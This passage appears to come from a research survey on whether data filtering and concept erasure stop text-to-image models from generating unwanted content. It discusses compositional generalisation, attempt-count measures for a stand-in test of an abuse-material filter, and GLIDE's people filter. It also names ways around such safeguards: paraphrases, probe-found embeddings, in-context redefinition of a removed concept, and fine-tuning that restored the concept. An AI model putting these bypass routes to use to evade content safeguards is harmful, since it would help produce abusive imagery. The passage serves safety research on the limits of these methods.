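Large models also compose concepts unevenly. Okawa and colleagues show that Stable Diffusion 2.1 draws lizards and goldfish in unusual colours but struggles with pandas, changing the background or lighting instead. They suggest that the model has probably not trained on pandas of different colours. In one of their own training sets, the only small objects were triangles, and a model trained on it drew small triangles when they asked for small circles. Further training on some of the missing combinations didn't fix this. A filter that left two attributes always appearing together could therefore prevent composition by accident, but the model would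 then confuse the two attributes in general.

### How much data the parts need

A model can compose only the parts it has learned to control separately, and learning to control a part takes a minimum number of examples. Okawa and colleagues varied how many of about 5,000 training drawings showed a large blue circle. The model began to change colours after about ten such drawings, but it began to change shapes only after a clear threshold at a higher number. New combinations needed more examples than familiar ones.

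A perfect filter is practically impossible at scale, but they concluded that it may not be necessary, because a model won't learn to generate a concept if the number of leftover examples stays below the threshold. However, the threshold for a real model is hard to determine, and later experiments are less encouraging.

In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained models on 4,000 pictures of blond people without glasses and between 64 and 4,000 pictures of non-blond people with glasses. No training picture was supposed to show both blond hair and glasses, yet the models generated blond people wearing glasses. The share of generated images showing this combination rose from about 0.1% with 750 pictures of people with glasses to 1.5% with 1,000.

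Those rates come from a test that didn't ask for the combination directly, so they measure how often it appears when little is done to elicit it. Kale and colleagues also tested the models with a sampling method meant to bring out the combination, this time black hair and glasses. The rate was 9% with only 64 pictures of glasses and 27% with 250. A developer relying on the first test might conclude that 750 pictures are harmless, although the second showed a substantial ability with fewer than a tenth as many.

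The absence of overlap depends on CelebA's attribute labels, so a few mislabelled pictures could have shown the combination. Detector errors could also matter at a rate as low as 0.1%. But a few mislabelled pictures are unlikely to explain a rate of 27%.

### A stand-in test with an imperfect filter

Creţu and colleagues studied a filter meant to stop people from using a model to create abuse material. They tested it with a harmless stand-in for the unwanted combination, a child wearing glasses. The filter removed pictures of children but left glasses in the data, and raters judged whether the generated images showed a child wearing glasses.

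They measured difficulty by the number of attempts a user needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-r)^n$. The measure is the smallest $n$ for which

$$1-(1-r)^n \ge \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the level of certainty required. For example, take $r = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.9$. Ten attempts give $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.893$, which is just short, and eleven give $1 - 0.8^{11} \approx 0.914$, so the answer is 11.

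Creţu and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 0.95. With a filter that found about 94% of the pictures of children in CC3M, at most 12 attempts were enough, which corresponds to a success rate of 22% to 24% per attempt. On LAION-Face, at most nine attempts were enough. The researchers attribute the difference to LAION-Face's larger size, but their filter also found a smaller share of the relevant pictures there, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

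Filtering made raters much less confident that the images showed the stand-in. They also judged the people in the filtered models' successful images to be more than seven years older than those from the unfiltered models. The criterion for success was generous, since a rater only had to be slightly confident.

The test also isn't a clean measure of composition, because thousands of pictures of children remained in the training data and some may have shown glasses. The models could have learned the stand-in partly from those direct examples. Kale and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that models combine parts that never appeared together, while the stand-in test better shows what an imperfect filter achieves in practice. Creţu and colleagues also acknowledge that glasses are simpler to add to a picture than the content they stand in for, so the number of attempts may not be the same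 for that content.

### A model trained without any people

OpenAI filtered much more broadly when it released GLIDE, an early text-to-image diffusion model. According to *GLIDE* (2021), the company started with several hundred million images and removed those that showed people or human-like objects, along with many violent images and some hate symbols. It tuned its person classifier to miss fewer than 1% of people, and a manual check of 1,024 images found none that it had missed. The researchers tried adversarial prompts on the filtered model and never got a recognisable image of a human.

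This is the clearest case of a filtered model that seems to lack the target concept, probably mainly because the filter was so broad. It removed faces and bodies everywhere, leaving the model little to compose them from, while a filter that removes only one combination leaves its parts in the data. The model was also small, at 300 million parameters, and larger models may be better at composing. The researchers report no instances of the concept in their own tests, but this doesn't show that no prompt would work.

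The GLIDE paper reports that steering the filtered model with a publicly available CLIP model, which had been trained on unfiltered data, produced some recognisable facial expressions. The same CLIP model gave images of about the same quality when paired with an unrelated image generator, so the faces probably came more from CLIP than from anything left in GLIDE. The experiment shows that a filtered model can regain some of a concept from another model attached to it.

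The filtering reduced GLIDE's general ability. OpenAI's researchers trained a model of the same size, with the same settings, on the unfiltered data, and it was much better at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. The filtered model also drew an orange triangle and a recycling symbol less faithfully, though the filter had not targeted either. The researchers suspect the smaller dataset was responsible. If so, part of the loss came from removing hundreds of other things that appeared in pictures with people, and a narrower filter would reduce the model's ability less.

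Creţu and colleagues argue that a model that can't draw people is far less general than any existing commercial or open model. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes how other developers fine-tuned the released GLIDE model on about 25 million captioned web images to restore its ability to draw people.

### What composition implies for the standard

Some researchers conclude that the filtered model is too lenient a reference for safety. If a filtered model produces an unwanted combination within a dozen attempts, an erasure method can match it perfectly and still leave the combination easy to generate. Friedrich and colleagues attribute most of the unsafe outputs that remained after filtering to composition. Bogen and colleagues argue more generally that retraining removes only information directly observable in the data, such as a particular picture, and may leave patterns that the model infers from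 everything else. They therefore keep "gold standard" in quotation marks.

Another response is to widen the filter to remove one of the parts entirely. A combination needs all of its parts, so a developer who wants to prevent cats in hats can remove either all cats or all hats, whichever is the smaller loss. Okawa and colleagues' results suggest that this could work if the filter leaves fewer examples of the part than the model needs to learn it. GLIDE suggests the same, but it also shows that a wider filter can prevent harmless uses of the part.

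Widening the filter also makes the filtered model a worse reference for a developer who objected only to the combination, because a model erased to match it could no longer draw any hats. Kale and colleagues list blocking a combination while preserving its parts as an open problem. They note that existing proposals have trouble classifying sensitive images reliably and may reduce quality on harmless ones.

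The opposite view is that composing is legitimate generalisation, which an eraser need not prevent. Researchers who delete individual images already allow an updated model to generate whatever it can generalise from the retained data. The same reasoning can apply to an artist who withdraws their work. If a model trained only on work by the artist's contemporaries produces something similar, the withdrawn pictures did not contribute to it, and the artist's objection to training on their work has been met.

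Whether a composed concept counts as a failure of erasure depends on whether the aim is to remove what the model learned from examples of the concept or to suppress outputs that show it. A filtered model that composes a cat in a hat is showing harmless generalisation, but a fake intimate picture of a real person would be as damaging if the model composed it as if the model had learned it directly.

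### Reintroducing knowledge at the time of use

Users can also supply the missing concept themselves. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even exact unlearning is not enough to control what a model can be used for. Their argument concerns language models, which can pick up new information from a prompt (in-context learning).

"UnUnlearning" (Shumailov et al., 2024) divides knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which follow from them. In its example, something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, and it still needs the concept of a cat. A user can then define a tiger in the prompt as a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers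 as if the concept had never been removed. The developer could prevent this only by removing the axioms, which would also damage the model's ability to handle zebras.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to regulate content also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs during use. They consider training a model to treat certain knowledge as off limits, but this requires predicting harmful uses in advance and probably wouldn't stop a user who splits a request into harmless pieces. They exclude privacy requests from the argument because the original purpose of unlearning was to let people withdraw their data.

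The argument applies to image generators to the extent that a description can replace a name. A user who can't get a tiger by name could ask for a large striped cat, and a model that composes well would probably draw something very close. But in the Sprigatito test, 20 descriptions failed to produce the character. Descriptions work less well when the missing concept depends on visual details that are hard to put into words than when it is a simple combination of retained parts. Image generators that accept example pictures in the prompt would reduce this problem, because the user could show those details.

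### Whether an eraser can do better than its reference

Shumailov and colleagues correctly argue that no unlearning method could remove knowledge better than never having trained on it, but an erasure method can suppress a composed concept more thoroughly than filtering does. Filtering only withholds examples of the unwanted combination, whereas an erasure method can train the model specifically against it.

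A simplified calculation shows how. Let $u$ be a model's noise estimate without a prompt, $a$ the change that "cat" makes to it, and $b$ the change that "hat" makes. If the two changes simply add up, which is the simplest case of the structure that Bradley describes, the response to "a cat in a hat" is

$$u + a + b$$

A filtered model learns $a$ from the other cats and $b$ from the other hats, so it composes the combination without ever training on it. No edit that preserves the responses to "cat" and "hat" separately can prevent this as long as the changes still add up. The eraser has to introduce a new term, $d$, that applies only when both words appear:

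$$u + a + b + d$$

If the eraser sets $d = -b$, the hat cancels out and the model draws an ordinary cat. Requests for cats alone or hats alone give the same pictures as before. Mapping "a cat in a hat" to the anchor "a cat" is meant to produce this result. Filtering can't produce $d$, because no caption in the retained data contains both words.

The filtered and erased models could differ greatly. If the filtered model draws a cat in a hat in 20% of attempts and the eraser reduces this to 0.2%, a user would need 14 attempts with the filtered model and 1,497 with the erased one to have a 95% chance of getting at least one. If erasure is judged by closeness to the filtered model, this reduction would count as an error, even though the developer wanted it.

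In a real network, $d$ is unlikely to affect only the one combination. A term that cancels hats on cats may also affect hats on dogs or scarves on cats. Erasing one artist's style also damages similar styles, which suggests that such spillover is common. The parts also remain in the model, so a paraphrase that avoids the word "hat", or an embedding found by a probe, may bypass the new term. An eraser can therefore do better than its reference on the prompts it covers and worse on others.

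The SafeCLIP model that Friedrich and colleagues trained on unfiltered data was safer than a filtered model. Filtering made it safer still, so a developer who wants to suppress a concept can use both filtering and erasing. The tilted distribution that George and colleagues derived from the original model is a more suitable target than a filtered model for an eraser meant to go beyond filtering, because it penalises every image that shows the concept, whether the model learned the concept directly or composed it.
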